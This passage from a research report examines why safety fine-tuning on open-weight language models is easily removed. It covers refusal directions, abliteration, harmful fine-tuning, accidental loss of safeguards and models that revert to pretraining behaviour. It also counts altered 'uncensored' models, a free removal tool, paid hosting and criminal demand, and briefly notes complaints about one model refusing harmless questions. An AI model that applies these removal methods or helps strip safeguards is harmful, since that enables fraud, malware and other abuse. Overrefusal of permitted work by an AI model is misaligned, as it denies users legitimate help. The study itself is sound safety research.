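The direction of the change is also a problem, because Ji and colleagues say that a lower γ means a better fit, while their formula implies that a higher γ does. Both values of γ rise in the theorem, so under the formula the new data would improve the fit to the old data instead of damaging it. The theorem is therefore better support for the idea that dataset size matters than for the claim that safety must deteriorate.

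The experiments provide more direct evidence. In one, the researchers fine-tuned a base model in three equal stages and saved a copy after each. They then trained earlier copies on answers from later ones, and later copies on answers from earlier ones. In all 27 comparisons, the training error was smaller when later copies were trained on earlier copies' answers. The comparisons covered three Llama models and three datasets. Some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. Answers from a less-trained copy may also be easier to predict, which would produce the same result without elasticity.

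In another experiment, closer to the practical problem, Ji and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe examples, then on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones. The models that had seen more safe examples started out safer but deteriorated faster and ended up less safe than those that had seen fewer. The decline slowed after the initial drop, as one would expect if the models were approaching their original behaviour.

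The drop was also faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining data. The researchers compared Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights, and versions of another small model at several stages of pretraining. They later saw the same general pattern in a Qwen model with 72 billion weights. If this pattern continues at larger scales, making models bigger or adding more of the usual safety data will not make refusals last longer. But the researchers did not follow any model through a developer's full pretraining and safety training.

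Elasticity isn't specific to harmful behaviour. When the researchers reversed the order and trained models first to write negative film reviews and then positive ones, the models again quickly reverted. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) extends the idea and finds that narrower fine-tuning data strengthens the rebound. It also cites earlier work in which researchers rapidly restored models after malicious fine-tuning, so a copy that is easy to change can also be easy to repair.

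### Knowledge that stayed in the model

Safety training does not erase what a model learned in pretraining, so an attacker with 100 examples does not have to teach it chemistry or programming. The attacker only has to train it to answer questions about those subjects, which takes much less data. This accounts for the small number of examples better than the other explanations do.

There is some evidence that safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests without removing its ability to answer them. Before any safety training, the small Llama 2 model answered most of the harmful requests that Qi and colleagues gave it. Yang and colleagues' experiments also support this, since their altered models answered harmful requests in categories and languages that were absent from the fine-tuning examples.

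The work on directions is even more persuasive, because Arditi and colleagues removed refusals without showing the models any harmful answers, so the change could not have taught them how to answer. The models' general abilities also barely changed. In the altered Llama 3 70B, accuracy fell from 79.9% to 79.8% on a test of general knowledge and from 91.2% to 90.8% on a test of mathematics. It fell more on a test of common misconceptions, from 61.8% to 59.5%, perhaps because its questions about conspiracies and stereotypes are close to topics that models refuse to discuss.

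Arditi and colleagues also point to earlier studies in which fine-tuning left most of a model's relevant internal mechanisms unchanged. In one, researchers trained a model to be less toxic, then found they could undo the change by adjusting a small number of weights.

A model can stop refusing harmful requests and still recognise them as harmful. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes experiments in which Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal but left the internal sign of harmfulness in place, so the model still had the information it would need to refuse.

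However, this explanation doesn't account for why refusal is so easy to remove, since a much stronger safeguard could in principle protect the same knowledge. One of the other explanations, such as shallow training or a small safety mechanism, is needed to account for the existing safeguard's weakness. An answer also doesn't prove that the model had the knowledge, because a model that is willing to answer can still be wrong. The explanation does predict that attackers would need far more effort if data filtering had kept the knowledge out of the model.

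### Why harmless fine-tuning can have the same effect

Dangerous knowledge survives safety fine-tuning, which also helps to explain why businesses can weaken a model's refusals by accident. If only a small change in behaviour stops the model from revealing that knowledge, training it for another purpose can disturb that change.

Qi and colleagues suggest that this could happen because of how answers begin. Chat models learn to open ordinary answers with stock phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but a company's training examples often go straight to the answer. Because the model gives these direct openings a low probability, the training makes large corrections to the first few tokens. These corrections can also change how the model opens refusals, even though the examples contain nothing harmful.

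The timing fits this account. When the researchers fine-tuned the small Llama 2 chat model to turn questions into database commands, the share of harmful requests it answered rose from 1.5% to 13.6% in the first ten updates to its weights, and only to 14.9% after more than 600. When they trained it to summarise conversations instead, the share reached 22.1% after ten updates and 25.5% by the end. In both cases, more than 85% of the increase came in the first ten updates, when the corrections to the opening tokens were largest.

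When the researchers made the first ten adjustments to the model smaller, training on summaries left the share of harmful answers at 3.8%, compared with 23.4% without this change. The model became just as good at summarising. This is useful for a business that wants to keep the safeguards, but it did not protect against deliberate removal, since training on 100 harmful examples still raised the share to 89.4%.

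Accidental loss of safety training also varies between models. Training on the same summaries raised Llama's share of harmful answers to 23.4%, but Gemma's only from 1.8% to 2.0%. The measured loss also depends on how answers are judged. Wei and colleagues reported that the small Llama 2 chat model failed to refuse 94% of harmful requests after training on 100 harmless examples, but they counted every answer without a refusal phrase as a failure to refuse. The same model's share of harmful answers was far lower in the 2023 experiments, where GPT-4 rated each answer.

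Researchers disagree about the cause. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) describes a group of studies that attribute the loss of safety to a few unusual examples in otherwise harmless data. On this view, they push the weights in directions that conflict with safety, so removing them should help. The paper itself proposes that the cause is instead in the geometry of the model's internal activity.

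*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that carefully selecting examples or directions may not be enough to preserve safeguards. Training on mathematics problems can weaken them, even though it may at first barely affect the parts of the model that matter for safety. The path of training is curved, and according to the paper's theory, this curvature can cause training to change those parts later. This would explain why avoiding them at the beginning sometimes fails. But most of the damage in Qi and colleagues' experiments came immediately, which doesn't fit this explanation, so accidental loss of safeguards may have more than one cause.

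### Is the fragility unavoidable?

All four explanations imply that safety training changes a model relatively little and leaves most of what it learned in pretraining intact. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026), which reviews the earlier experiments, likewise describes safeguards disappearing while general abilities remain. The explanations differ on whether more safety training would help. Qi and colleagues got better results by training the model to recover from a harmful start, while Ji and colleagues found that more safe examples led to a faster decline. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because Ji and colleagues added more ordinary examples and did not train their models to recover.

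Most of the direct evidence comes from older models. Qi and colleagues used Llama 2 and the first Gemma models, Wei and colleagues used only Llama 2, and Ji and colleagues used no models released after 2024. Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the opening words of the answer may not matter in the same way.

The account based on directions has the best support on recent models. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses it to study Qwen3-8B (2025), and abliteration also worked on GLM-5.3 (2026). This shows that a simple edit can still remove most refusals, but not that a single direction controls them. Kimi K2.5 kept its core abilities after losing nearly all its refusals, which also fits the idea that knowledge survives.

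This fragility may be avoidable. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* gives a theorem about why standard training is shallow, but its analysis also suggests changing the training so that it reaches later tokens. Safety mechanisms may also be small because of current methods. Wei and colleagues propose making the safety-critical parts of a model harder to separate from its useful ones, so that removing them would damage the model more.

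Ji and colleagues make the stronger claim that language models inherently resist alignment. But their theory is about the balance between datasets, which a developer can change. If the pretraining data contained less harmful material, a model that returned to its original behaviour would be safer. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that cleaning the data could help but consider it expensive. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) proposes beginning safety training during pretraining, though it describes deep alignment as an open challenge.

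*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* comes closest to showing that the weakness is built in. But its result concerns accidental damage from ordinary training, and it depends on properties of the model and the new task that might not hold for a different kind of model. Someone with the weights, enough data and enough computing power could still retrain almost any model, so a safeguard that nobody can ever remove is probably out of reach, but 100 examples may not always be enough to remove one.

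## What difference does it make that many people can try?

Even a safeguard that defeats almost everyone may fail once the weights are public, because so many people can try to remove it. Suppose N people each attempt this, each succeeds with probability p, and no attempt affects another. One person fails with probability 1 − p, so all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N, which gives:

probability of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^N

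If each person has a one in 10,000 chance of succeeding and 50,000 people try, the probability that at least one succeeds is about 99.3%. With 5,000 people, it is about 39%. To reduce the risk from 50,000 people to about 1%, the developer would have to make each person's chance roughly 500 times smaller, or about one in five million.

The number of people trying also affects how soon someone succeeds. If each attempt has a one in 10,000 chance of success, the first success comes after 10,000 attempts on average. That takes 73 days if 50,000 people try each year at a steady rate, and two years if 5,000 do. But if removal takes at least ten hours of work, the wait will be at least ten hours however many people try.

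These figures only illustrate how the formula behaves. A competent person would almost certainly succeed in undoing ordinary safety fine-tuning, since Hossain and colleagues found a working attack on all 21 of their models. One such person is enough, so having more people try adds little. The number of people trying matters more for stronger safeguards that would stop most of them.

### Why one success is enough

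Copy protection for music, films and software ran into the same problem in the days of Napster, an early file-sharing service. *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, by Biddle, England and two colleagues at Microsoft, assumes that some users will obtain any widely distributed item in a form they can copy, that users will copy it if they can and want to, and that fast connections link them. It follows that any protection will leak, because some fraction of users, "possibly experts", will overcome it, and everyone else can then get a copy without having to break the protection themselves.

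A model's weights are a file that people can copy and share. Someone who downloads an altered version needs the hardware to run it, but not the training examples, skill or computing power that went into removing the safeguards.

People can share the method for undoing safety fine-tuning as well as the resulting model file. Biddle and colleagues ask whether breaking one copy under any protection system gives people a way to break all the others. The DVD system had this weakness, and code for defeating it spread through websites, newsgroups and T-shirts, although US law in principle made developing it a crime. Public weights are an extreme case because every copy is identical. If someone also turns the method into a tool, people with little skill can repeat the work on other models.

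After the first success, the number of people involved matters more for use than for supply, because a tenth altered copy of the same model adds little, while ten thousand more users could add a lot. On one file-sharing network that Biddle and colleagues at Microsoft discuss, a tiny fraction of the computers provided most of the files. This concentration gives the authorities a target, and legal action effectively closed Napster. But Biddle and colleagues expected copying to continue among groups of friends, where it is much harder to police.

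### The best shot and the weakest link

Economists have a vocabulary for tasks in which one person can settle the outcome for everyone. It comes from the study of public goods, which benefit a whole community regardless of who paid for them. The usual theory adds up everyone's contributions. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer examined two other rules, "best shot", in which only the largest contribution counts, and "weakest link", in which only the smallest does. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a short correction to that paper, writes the second as:

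X = min xᵢ

Here X is the amount available to the community and xᵢ is the contribution of person i. Replacing the minimum with the maximum gives the best-shot rule.

Anderson and Moore's *The Economics of Information Security* illustrates the rules with a medieval city. If each family guards one stretch of wall against a siege, the city's safety depends on the laziest family. If champions settle disputes in single combat, it depends on the best knight. In a war of attrition, it depends on the sum of everyone's efforts.

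Removing a safeguard is a best-shot task, because the most capable and determined person can do it for everyone. Keeping it on every copy requires everyone to cooperate, which makes that a weakest-link task.

More people make a weakest-link system less reliable only if they differ from one another. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* models people who weigh the cost of their effort against the benefit of a working system. Reliability then depends on the person with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost. That ratio is likely to be lower in a larger and more varied group, so reliability is likely to fall. Most people who download a model may not want to remove its refusals, but the outcome depends on those most inclined to do so.

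The same theory raises a difficulty for the formula, because if one person's success serves everyone who wants an unrestricted model, each of them has a reason to leave the work to others. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, predicted that such free-riding would be greatest under the best-shot rule and least under the weakest-link rule, and their experiments strongly confirmed this.

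*The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests* (Chowdhury and Topolyan, 2016) analyses a contest between best-shot attackers, whose highest individual effort counts, and weakest-link defenders, whose lowest counts. In every equilibrium (where no one gains by changing course alone), only one attacker makes any effort. If every attacker values winning at v₁, every defender values it at v₂, and the defenders settle on the highest effort that none of them would want to reduce, the equations imply that the attackers win with probability v₁/(v₁ + v₂). This probability does not depend on the number of attackers, and it is 50% when the two values are equal.

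The number of people trying probably matters more in practice than in this contest. Some people want credit for being first or a private copy, and most don't know who else is working on the problem, so they have less reason to leave it to others. The contest also counts only the greatest effort, which leaves out the chance that a second attacker's different idea is the one that works. Still, free-riding is a good reason not to treat 50,000 downloads as 50,000 attempts.

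### Removal by people who mean well

The person who removes a safeguard need not intend any harm. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group in which any member can take an action that affects everyone, and each wants to act only if the action would do good. If the action is harmful, a larger group is more likely to include someone who overestimates its benefits enough to go ahead, a problem the paper calls the unilateralist's curse.

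In their model, the action has a true value V, which is negative if it does harm. Each person estimates V with a random error, and F(d) is the probability that the error is no greater than d. The chance that one person wrongly thinks a harmful action is beneficial is:

p = 1 − F(−V)

The chance that at least one of N people acts is again 1 − (1 − p)^N. If V is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, each person has about a 16% chance of wrongly judging the action to be beneficial. The chance that someone acts is about 50% with four people and 97% with twenty. In this example, nobody is selfish and the errors average out to zero.

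Someone with access to open weights may publish an altered model because they regard refusals as censorship or believe the model will help researchers, and they may be right. Lermen and colleagues decided against releasing their altered Llama 2, but their decision did not prevent other teams with the same skills from releasing one. The p in the original formula therefore combines ability with willingness. If one downloader in 100 could remove a safeguard, and one in 100 of those would publish the result, p is one in 10,000.

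Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position should confer, hold a vote, follow existing laws and customs, or set themselves a higher bar for acting alone. In one version of the model, if only one person can act, that person should do so whenever they estimate the value of acting to be above zero. If two people can act, each should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and if four can, above 1. Similar restraint has worked among scientists. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists suspended research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until attendees at a February 1975 conference agreed on guidelines.

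Those biologists could identify and talk to one another. People who download a model are mostly anonymous, and a norm of restraint does little if even a few capable people ignore it. The curse is also worse for irreversible actions, such as publishing an altered model.

Bostrom and colleagues concede that mavericks have often brought about progress, and that a rule of deferring to one's peers might have stopped Daniel Ellsberg from leaking the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) adds that institutions often catch individual mistakes. For example, a researcher can reasonably send a promising malaria drug to the next stage despite signs of side effects, because later stages exist to find them. He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and gives future AI as an example of all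 three. Later barriers could likewise stop someone with an altered model from doing much harm, but they would not make it less likely that someone removes the safety fine-tuning.

### The developer moves first

A developer has to choose a model's safeguards before releasing it, but other people can try to remove them for as long as the files exist, using methods that nobody had thought of at release.

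People who try to protect their photos from facial recognition have the same problem. Radiya-Dixit and Hong (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, tested two tools that slightly alter a picture before its owner posts it online. The alteration is meant to make any recognition system trained on the picture fail to identify the person later. One of the tools had more than 500,000 downloads. But the owner cannot improve the alteration once a company has collected the picture, while the company can wait for better recognition technology or use the tool itself to train a system that resists it. Radiya-Dixit and Hong therefore conclude that there will be no arms race.

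Meta released the language model Llama 2 in 2023, too early to protect it against the method of suppressing refusals that Arditi and colleagues published in 2024. The comparison with photos is imperfect because people lose interest in a language model as better ones appear, whereas a person's face stays recognisable for decades.

Moving first would matter less if a developer could make safety fine-tuning so difficult to remove that nobody tried. Varian describes a contest in which the attacker gives up if effort is less of a burden to the defender, relative to what is at stake, than to the attacker. The defender then does just enough to deter the attacker. But each side in that contest can adjust to the other, whereas a developer who publishes weights has to choose a level of protection once. That protection must deter the most motivated attacker using the easiest method that anyone will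 ever find.

### Where the arithmetic misleads

The formula's weakest assumption is that attempts are independent. People read the same papers and use the same software, so a safeguard that defeats one of them may defeat them all. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a safeguard has a flaw that gives each person a one in 5,000 chance of success, and a 50% chance that it has no flaw anyone can exploit. The average chance per person is still one in 10,000, but with 50,000 people the probability that at least one succeeds is about 50%, not the 99.3% the formula gives, and adding more people hardly changes it. A new method would change it, because a safeguard that nobody can exploit this year may become exploitable next year, and publishing the method would raise everyone's chances at once.

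Skill and motive are also unevenly spread, but this weakens the argument less than one might expect. If ten of the 50,000 people are experts with an even chance of success and the rest have no chance, the average chance is still one in 10,000, and the probability that at least one succeeds is 99.9%. But the risk then depends entirely on the ten experts, and doubling the number of novices would not change it. Download counts are therefore a poor guide to N. The number of capable people who want to remove the safeguard would be a much better guide, but it is harder to find out.

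Attackers have to start again with each new model. If the first success takes 73 days on average, a safeguard has about a two-in-three chance of surviving its first month and about a one-in-twelve chance of surviving six months. The delay could still cover the period when the model is most in demand. Biddle and colleagues observed that copy protection typically lasted months to years, although mostly on material that few people wanted to copy. For language models, the delay helps little if the method that worked on the last model also works on the next. The release of a better model also doesn't by itself make the old one less dangerous.

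Finally, an altered copy may not be much good. Careless removal of safety fine-tuning can ruin a model's abilities, as it did with Hossain and colleagues' Qwen3-8B. Users may also struggle to tell a good copy from a bad one. Anderson and Moore describe a similar problem in the software market, where buyers can't judge how secure a product is and so won't pay more for a more secure one. The problem is milder with models because anyone can try one before relying on it, but people asking about a subject they don't understand may not notice wrong answers. The formula gives the chance that someone succeeds, so success has to mean producing a copy that people would want to use.

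### When a large community can defend

Supporters of open release reply that having many people involved also helps the defence. Outsiders can examine public weights, find weaknesses and build better safeguards, and much of the research on why refusals are fragile has depended on open-weight models. Finding flaws depends on the combined effort of everyone looking, so each extra person helps.

Research on software security provides some evidence. Anderson and Moore review research on FreeBSD, an operating system whose code is public. Different people tended to find the same flaws, so repairing one was likely to deprive an attacker of a flaw they could use. The rate of new flaws reported in the system's unchanged core fell over six years. Another team found that disclosing flaws publicly led to more attacks but also made companies repair their products faster.

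A larger defence doesn't always win, however. In *Why Information Security is Hard*, Anderson (2001) imagines a program with a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds one bug. A defender who tests for 10 million hours a year finds many more, but has probably missed that one. Anderson puts the chance that the defender has found it at 10%, although his own figures imply about 1%, which strengthens his point. He suggests that defenders could do better if one repair removed a whole class of bugs, or if designers made the critical part of the system small enough to check completely.

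The comparison with software no longer holds once someone has found the flaw. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that disclosing software flaws often favours defence but that this cannot be assumed for AI research. Much depends on whether an adequate defence is possible. A software company can send out a repair, which most customers want because it protects them, but someone who has deliberately removed a model's refusals does not want them back.

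A model's refusals mostly protect people other than its user, so the user has less incentive to keep them. Anderson and Moore recount Varian's observation in 2000 that a sensible person might pay $20 for antivirus software to stop a virus from destroying their own hard disk, but not to stop their computer from joining an attack on someone else. Even if a community builds an excellent safeguard and offers it for free, the people it is meant to restrain can decline it.

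The community's work helps businesses that lose safeguards by accident, since they have good reason to install a repair, and it can improve the next model before release. But when someone removes safeguards deliberately, defenders have to protect potential victims without the attacker's cooperation. In computer security, they can do this by finding and repairing a flaw before anyone exploits it, because a repaired machine resists that attack whichever model the attacker uses. Where no such repair exists, or where it takes years to reach everyone, even a large community of defenders cannot offset one person's decision to keep an altered copy.

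## How often is it done in practice, and by whom?

By March 2026, people had published on Hugging Face at least 3,471 models with deliberately weakened safeguards, along with more than 8,000 repackaged copies. Over a thousand accounts produced the models, but three accounts made more than half of the copies. The number of people who use them is much less certain, because using a downloaded model leaves almost no public trace.

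### What researchers have counted

In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) searched Hugging Face for repositories (pages that usually hold one model each) labelled with words such as "uncensored". By 9 September 2025 he had found 8,608, from 1,303 accounts. These made up about 0.4% of the more than 2 million models Hugging Face then hosted.

A keyword search can mistake unaltered models for altered ones, since a term like "roleplay" could also describe models that still refuse harmful requests. It also misses altered models whose names don't hint at the change. Sokhansanj therefore tested 20 of the altered models, along with five unmodified ones, on 50 requests that a safe model should refuse. GPT-5 graded the answers. In a sample of 300 answers, its grades matched Sokhansanj's 99.7% of the time on whether the model had complied.

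On average, the unmodified models complied fully or partly with 19.2% of the requests, and the modified models with 80.0%. Larger modified models were no more compliant than smaller ones. Compliance with harmful requests, such as one for a phishing script, rose from almost zero to more than 75%.

Not all of the 50 requests were dangerous. Some were based on Chinese rules on political speech, including one for a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty. One DeepSeek model also considerably raised the average for the unmodified models, complying with 39% of requests while the other four complied with 18% or fewer. The altered models still failed to comply with a fifth of the requests, mostly by refusing, so a model labeled "uncensored" won't necessarily comply with every request.

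Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, tried to find uncensored models that a keyword search would miss. They reasoned that a model is probably uncensored if someone trained it on a collection of harmful answers or built it from another uncensored model. They mapped how 17,104 models and 1,309 datasets descended from one another, labelled 2,436 of the models as censored or uncensored, and trained a program to classify the rest. In tests on the labelled models, the program was right about 99% of the time, compared with 74% for keyword matching.

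Researchers had identified 11,598 uncensored models by July 2025. They tested 84 of these models on 55 harmful requests and got answers without a refusal phrase 69% of the time, compared with 23% for 22 censored models. Some of those answers may have been useless, since the test only looked for refusal phrases, but two other language models also rated the uncensored models' answers as much more harmful than the censored models' answers.

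Lin and colleagues were studying cybercrime, so they included any model without proper safeguards, whether or not anyone had removed them. Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model that never had safeguards, tops their list with 20 million downloads. Their average of 15,461 downloads per model implies a total of about 179 million, and the ten most popular models account for nearly half of that. Several of those ten are original releases, so the total is a poor measure of demand for altered models.

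### Growth since 2023

The number of new uncensored models that Lin and colleagues found rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. Sokhansanj saw growth slow in mid-2025, which he thought was because developers were releasing fewer notable models for others to alter.

The slowdown didn't last. For *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), which covers January 2024 to early March 2026, 10a Labs used GPT-5 to sort 17,727 repositories. It found 3,471 original altered models and 8,164 repackaged copies, which other people had compressed or converted to run on different machines. Producers published about 89 originals a month until November 2025 and about 338 a month over the next four and a half months.

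10a Labs attributes the jump to a free tool that automates abliteration. Hugging Face had no models made with the tool in October 2025. In November it had 132, or 55.5% of that month's originals, and in early 2026 the tool accounted for 54% of new ones.

The tool clearly contributed to the growth, but it can't explain all of it. If it accounted for 54% of the 338 originals a month, people using other methods made about 155, well above the earlier 89. More than half of the new producers also seem to have used other methods. 10a Labs credits the tool with expanding the number of producers from roughly 640 to more than 1,055, but the tool's users made an average of 4.6 models each, so the 800 or so models made with it probably came from fewer than 200 people.

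Another count covers only models altered by abliteration. Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 of them in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report. The report also cites research by the National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center (NCITE), a consortium based at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, which found that abliterated models outnumbered those altered in other ways. In September, after demonstrating such models to members of Congress, NCITE (2026) put the number at "more than 5,000", up from none in 2023. The two figures may be consistent, since "more than 5,000" is only a minimum.

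In the 10a Labs data, each original had an average of 2.4 repackaged copies. At that rate, 6,000 listings would represent about 1,800 originals, so neither the 5,000 nor the 6,000 figure is a count of the separate times people removed safeguards.

### How soon after release

In May 2026, the Financial Times used the same free tool to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3. This took less than ten minutes and no specialist hardware, according to the newspaper's story, reprinted in The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. The altered model answered a question about a poison that the original had refused to answer.

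*Badllama 3* reported altering a smaller Llama model in five minutes in 2024, half the time the Financial Times took. But specialists did that on a data-centre chip, while the newspaper used a free download. Noam Schwartz, chief executive of Alice, a security company that worked on the tests with the newspaper, told NPR that the job used to need a senior data scientist and that anyone with a $400 laptop could now do it. Alice tests the safety of models for their developers, so it benefits from concern about the problem. A $400 laptop would also have room for only a small model.

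Alice also ran its own tests, described in *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb* (Orr, 2026). It used the tool on six models and gave each one 110 dangerous requests. The altered models complied with 96–100% of them. Nvidia's Nemotron had refused every request before the change and complied with every request afterwards, so its strong safety training gave it no extra protection. These rates are higher than the 80% that Sokhansanj found, perhaps because Alice used one recent method, while his sample included models that different people had altered in different ways. Neither result shows that the answers were correct.

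The tool's developer told the Financial Times that he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. He also claimed that people had used the tool to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times. He has an interest in showing that the tool is popular, but the number of models is plausible. About 800 originals by early March, with the usual number of repackaged copies, would come to about 2,700 listings, and people had two more months to make others. The claims about the 90 minutes and the downloads are harder to check.

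Safeguards on larger models take longer to remove. According to *Guardrails Under Test*, a July 2026 article on terrorist misuse of AI, people have stripped the safeguards from large open-weight models within days of release, and the altered versions circulate on the same public sites as the originals. So the first successful removal of ordinary safety fine-tuning now comes within hours or days of a model's release.

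### Many producers, few suppliers

The phrase "many independent actors" describes the people who make altered models fairly well. 10a Labs counted at least 1,055 producers, 61% of whom had published only one altered model, though the 22 most active made 31% of the originals.

The phrase "many independent actors" fits the producers much better than the repackagers, who supply most users. Three accounts made 52% of all repackaged copies, and one of them made 36%. These copies matter because many are small enough for a home computer or work with popular software. Only 24% of producers also repackage models. The repackagers take models from public pages, with no sign that they coordinate with the producers, and the busiest account accepts requests from the public. Other people made about 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 originals.

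Downloads are just as concentrated. Of the 1,303 accounts that Sokhansanj found, the top five received 60.6% of the downloads and the top 20 received 85.8%.

Even these figures may overstate how many separate suppliers there are. Sokhansanj thought the busiest account belonged to one person, but 10a Labs reports that its operators describe themselves as a team, and that the owner of another of the three largest accounts claims to be a member.

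The producers aren't fully independent of one another either, because more than half of new originals in early 2026 were made with a single tool. A safeguard that defeated this tool would stop many of them at once. But producers who don't use it would still make more altered models a month than the whole community averaged before the tool appeared.

The supply of altered models doesn't seem to depend on any single account. One account that once supplied many of the most popular compressed models has become less active, yet the number of altered models has kept growing. Another of the three largest repackagers has disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its models, since 10a Labs collected its data. But Lin and colleagues found that a third of the uncensored models on Hugging Face had already spread to five other platforms.

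Producers mostly alter models that are popular and easy to run. About 41% of the repositories that 10a Labs examined held models with 3 billion to 8 billion weights, which can run on laptops and home graphics cards. Most altered models are far smaller than the strongest open-weight models, although people have altered those too. The share based on Chinese models rose from 1% in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, then stayed between 43% and 51%. 10a Labs attributes the rise to the wide use of Alibaba's Qwen models, not to a preference for Chinese models.

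### What the numbers cannot show

Altered models get far fewer downloads than popular originals. Sokhansanj recorded 43.1 million downloads for his whole collection, although figures were missing for about a tenth of the repositories. A single original model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million at the time. According to *The ATOM Report* (2026), about 1,500 leading open models had more than 3 billion downloads between November 2023 and March 2026. Those models averaged about 2 million downloads each, while the altered repositories with download counts averaged about 5,500. The comparison is uneven because *The ATOM Report* covers the most prominent models, while Sokhansanj counted every repository that matched his search terms.

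Even the 13 million that the tool developer claims is small by this standard. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b would reach it in a little over four months at the 3 million a month that Casper and colleagues reported.

Repeat downloads by the same person can inflate these figures. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) uses Hugging Face's internal records, with duplicates removed, because the public counts are less precise. The public counts can also be too low, because a company may download a model once and serve thousands of customers, and people can share copies without using Hugging Face.

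It isn't clear which versions people download most. Sokhansanj found that compressed models made up 47.5% of the repositories he could classify but only 10.1% of downloads. This seems to conflict with his finding that the busiest account received 21.5% of all downloads, because 10a Labs identifies that account as a maker of compressed copies. He inferred the formats from labels, which are often missing or unclear, so the 10.1% may be too low.

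Repository counts include only the altered models that people have published, and the number they have made may be quite different. A hobbyist may publish a model to share it or gain a reputation, but a criminal with a working copy has no reason to publish it.

Applications are better evidence of use. 10a Labs found 1,643 projects on GitHub, a site for sharing software, that used or recommended an uncensored model. About 37% were general chatbots, 16% were cybersecurity tools, and 16% were document-processing programs. The number of new projects rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. Most of the increase came before the automated tool could have had much effect.

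Convenience seems to matter more than the number of altered models available. One family of altered models powered 30% of the projects, mainly because a popular program for running models at home lets users install them with one command. But few of the projects attracted much attention. They averaged about seven "stars", GitHub's equivalent of likes.

### Paid hosting

People who can't afford the hardware for the largest altered models can now pay a company to run one. In September 2026, a start-up in Palo Alto launched a hosted version of GLM-5.3 without many of its usual safeguards, according to Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*. The company says it removed the mechanisms behind refusals without changing the model's other abilities, and that the model still won't write text describing child sexual abuse or self-harm.

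Customers can use the service through a web browser or connect it to their own software. They can also add their own restrictions, but the company had not yet introduced robust identity checks, according to SC Media's summary of TechCrunch's reporting. Two months earlier, *Guardrails Under Test* had warned that someone might offer such a stripped model from a permissive jurisdiction, though this company did so from California.

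Others had already sold access to weaker models. In 2025, Lin and colleagues identified 52 web applications that ran on uncensored models. One reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many of whom paid $19.99 a month. 10a Labs describes another company that sold access to altered models for $0.20 to $0.50 per million input tokens. Hobbyists and businesses are hard to separate, because this company had commissioned one of its models from the producer of the model family used in 30% of the GitHub projects, and other people then repackaged that model 73 times.

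Paid hosting of uncensored models was still unusual in October 2025, when Sokhansanj found only one among the 529 models on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models. Criminals may continue to prefer a private copy, because a host can keep records and close accounts.

### Why people do it

Many users want fewer needless refusals. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, customers complained that it refused harmless questions about cybersecurity and biology. They could not alter Fable 5 because it is a closed model. Gizmodo suggests that the Palo Alto company is trying to attract developers with this complaint.

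That company also presents its service as a tool for security testing. Its co-founder argues that defenders need to reproduce what attackers do to move as quickly as they do. SC Media reports that some cybersecurity firms value altered models for advanced testing, while others prefer to fine-tune existing ones. Sam Hunter, who leads research at NCITE, told NPR that police could use an altered model to simulate terrorist attacks.

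Fiction and pornography are another large part of the demand. Lin and colleagues found that erotic role-play and storytelling were common uses of uncensored models, both in public applications and on underground forums. Some of the role-play involved the sexual abuse of children, so this category includes serious crime as well as legal adult material.

Direct records of what users ask for are rare. AI Forensics monitored requests to image tools on Hugging Face and found that 73% were sexual (*Unmoderated by Design*, 2026). Most of these were requests to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. People may use chat models differently, but the finding shows how much can go unseen when nobody records requests.

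Some people object on principle to a few companies setting the limits. The developer of the free tool told NPR he finds it stifling that a "very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable. He also fears that the powerful will strengthen their hold on power if only they have unrestricted models. He compares AI to a search engine and accepts that criminals will use it, as they use other tools. These views help explain why he gives the software away and is working to keep it available if websites start removing altered models.

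Other users want help with crime. 10a Labs classified 411 of the GitHub projects, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, including programs for fraud, hacking and writing malware. It judged the other 75% ambiguous, meaning they could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. These are shares of published projects, not of users, and criminals have good reason to keep their projects private.

Lin and colleagues looked for criminals more directly and found 32 listings related to uncensored models on three underground forums. Experienced members were teaching newcomers to build cheap substitutes for the criminal chatbots on sale there. According to Alice's research, a user on another cybercrime forum asked how to get around a model's safeguards to make scam calls. Another user recommended the free tool that the Financial Times had tested.

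## Can weights be trained to resist tampering?

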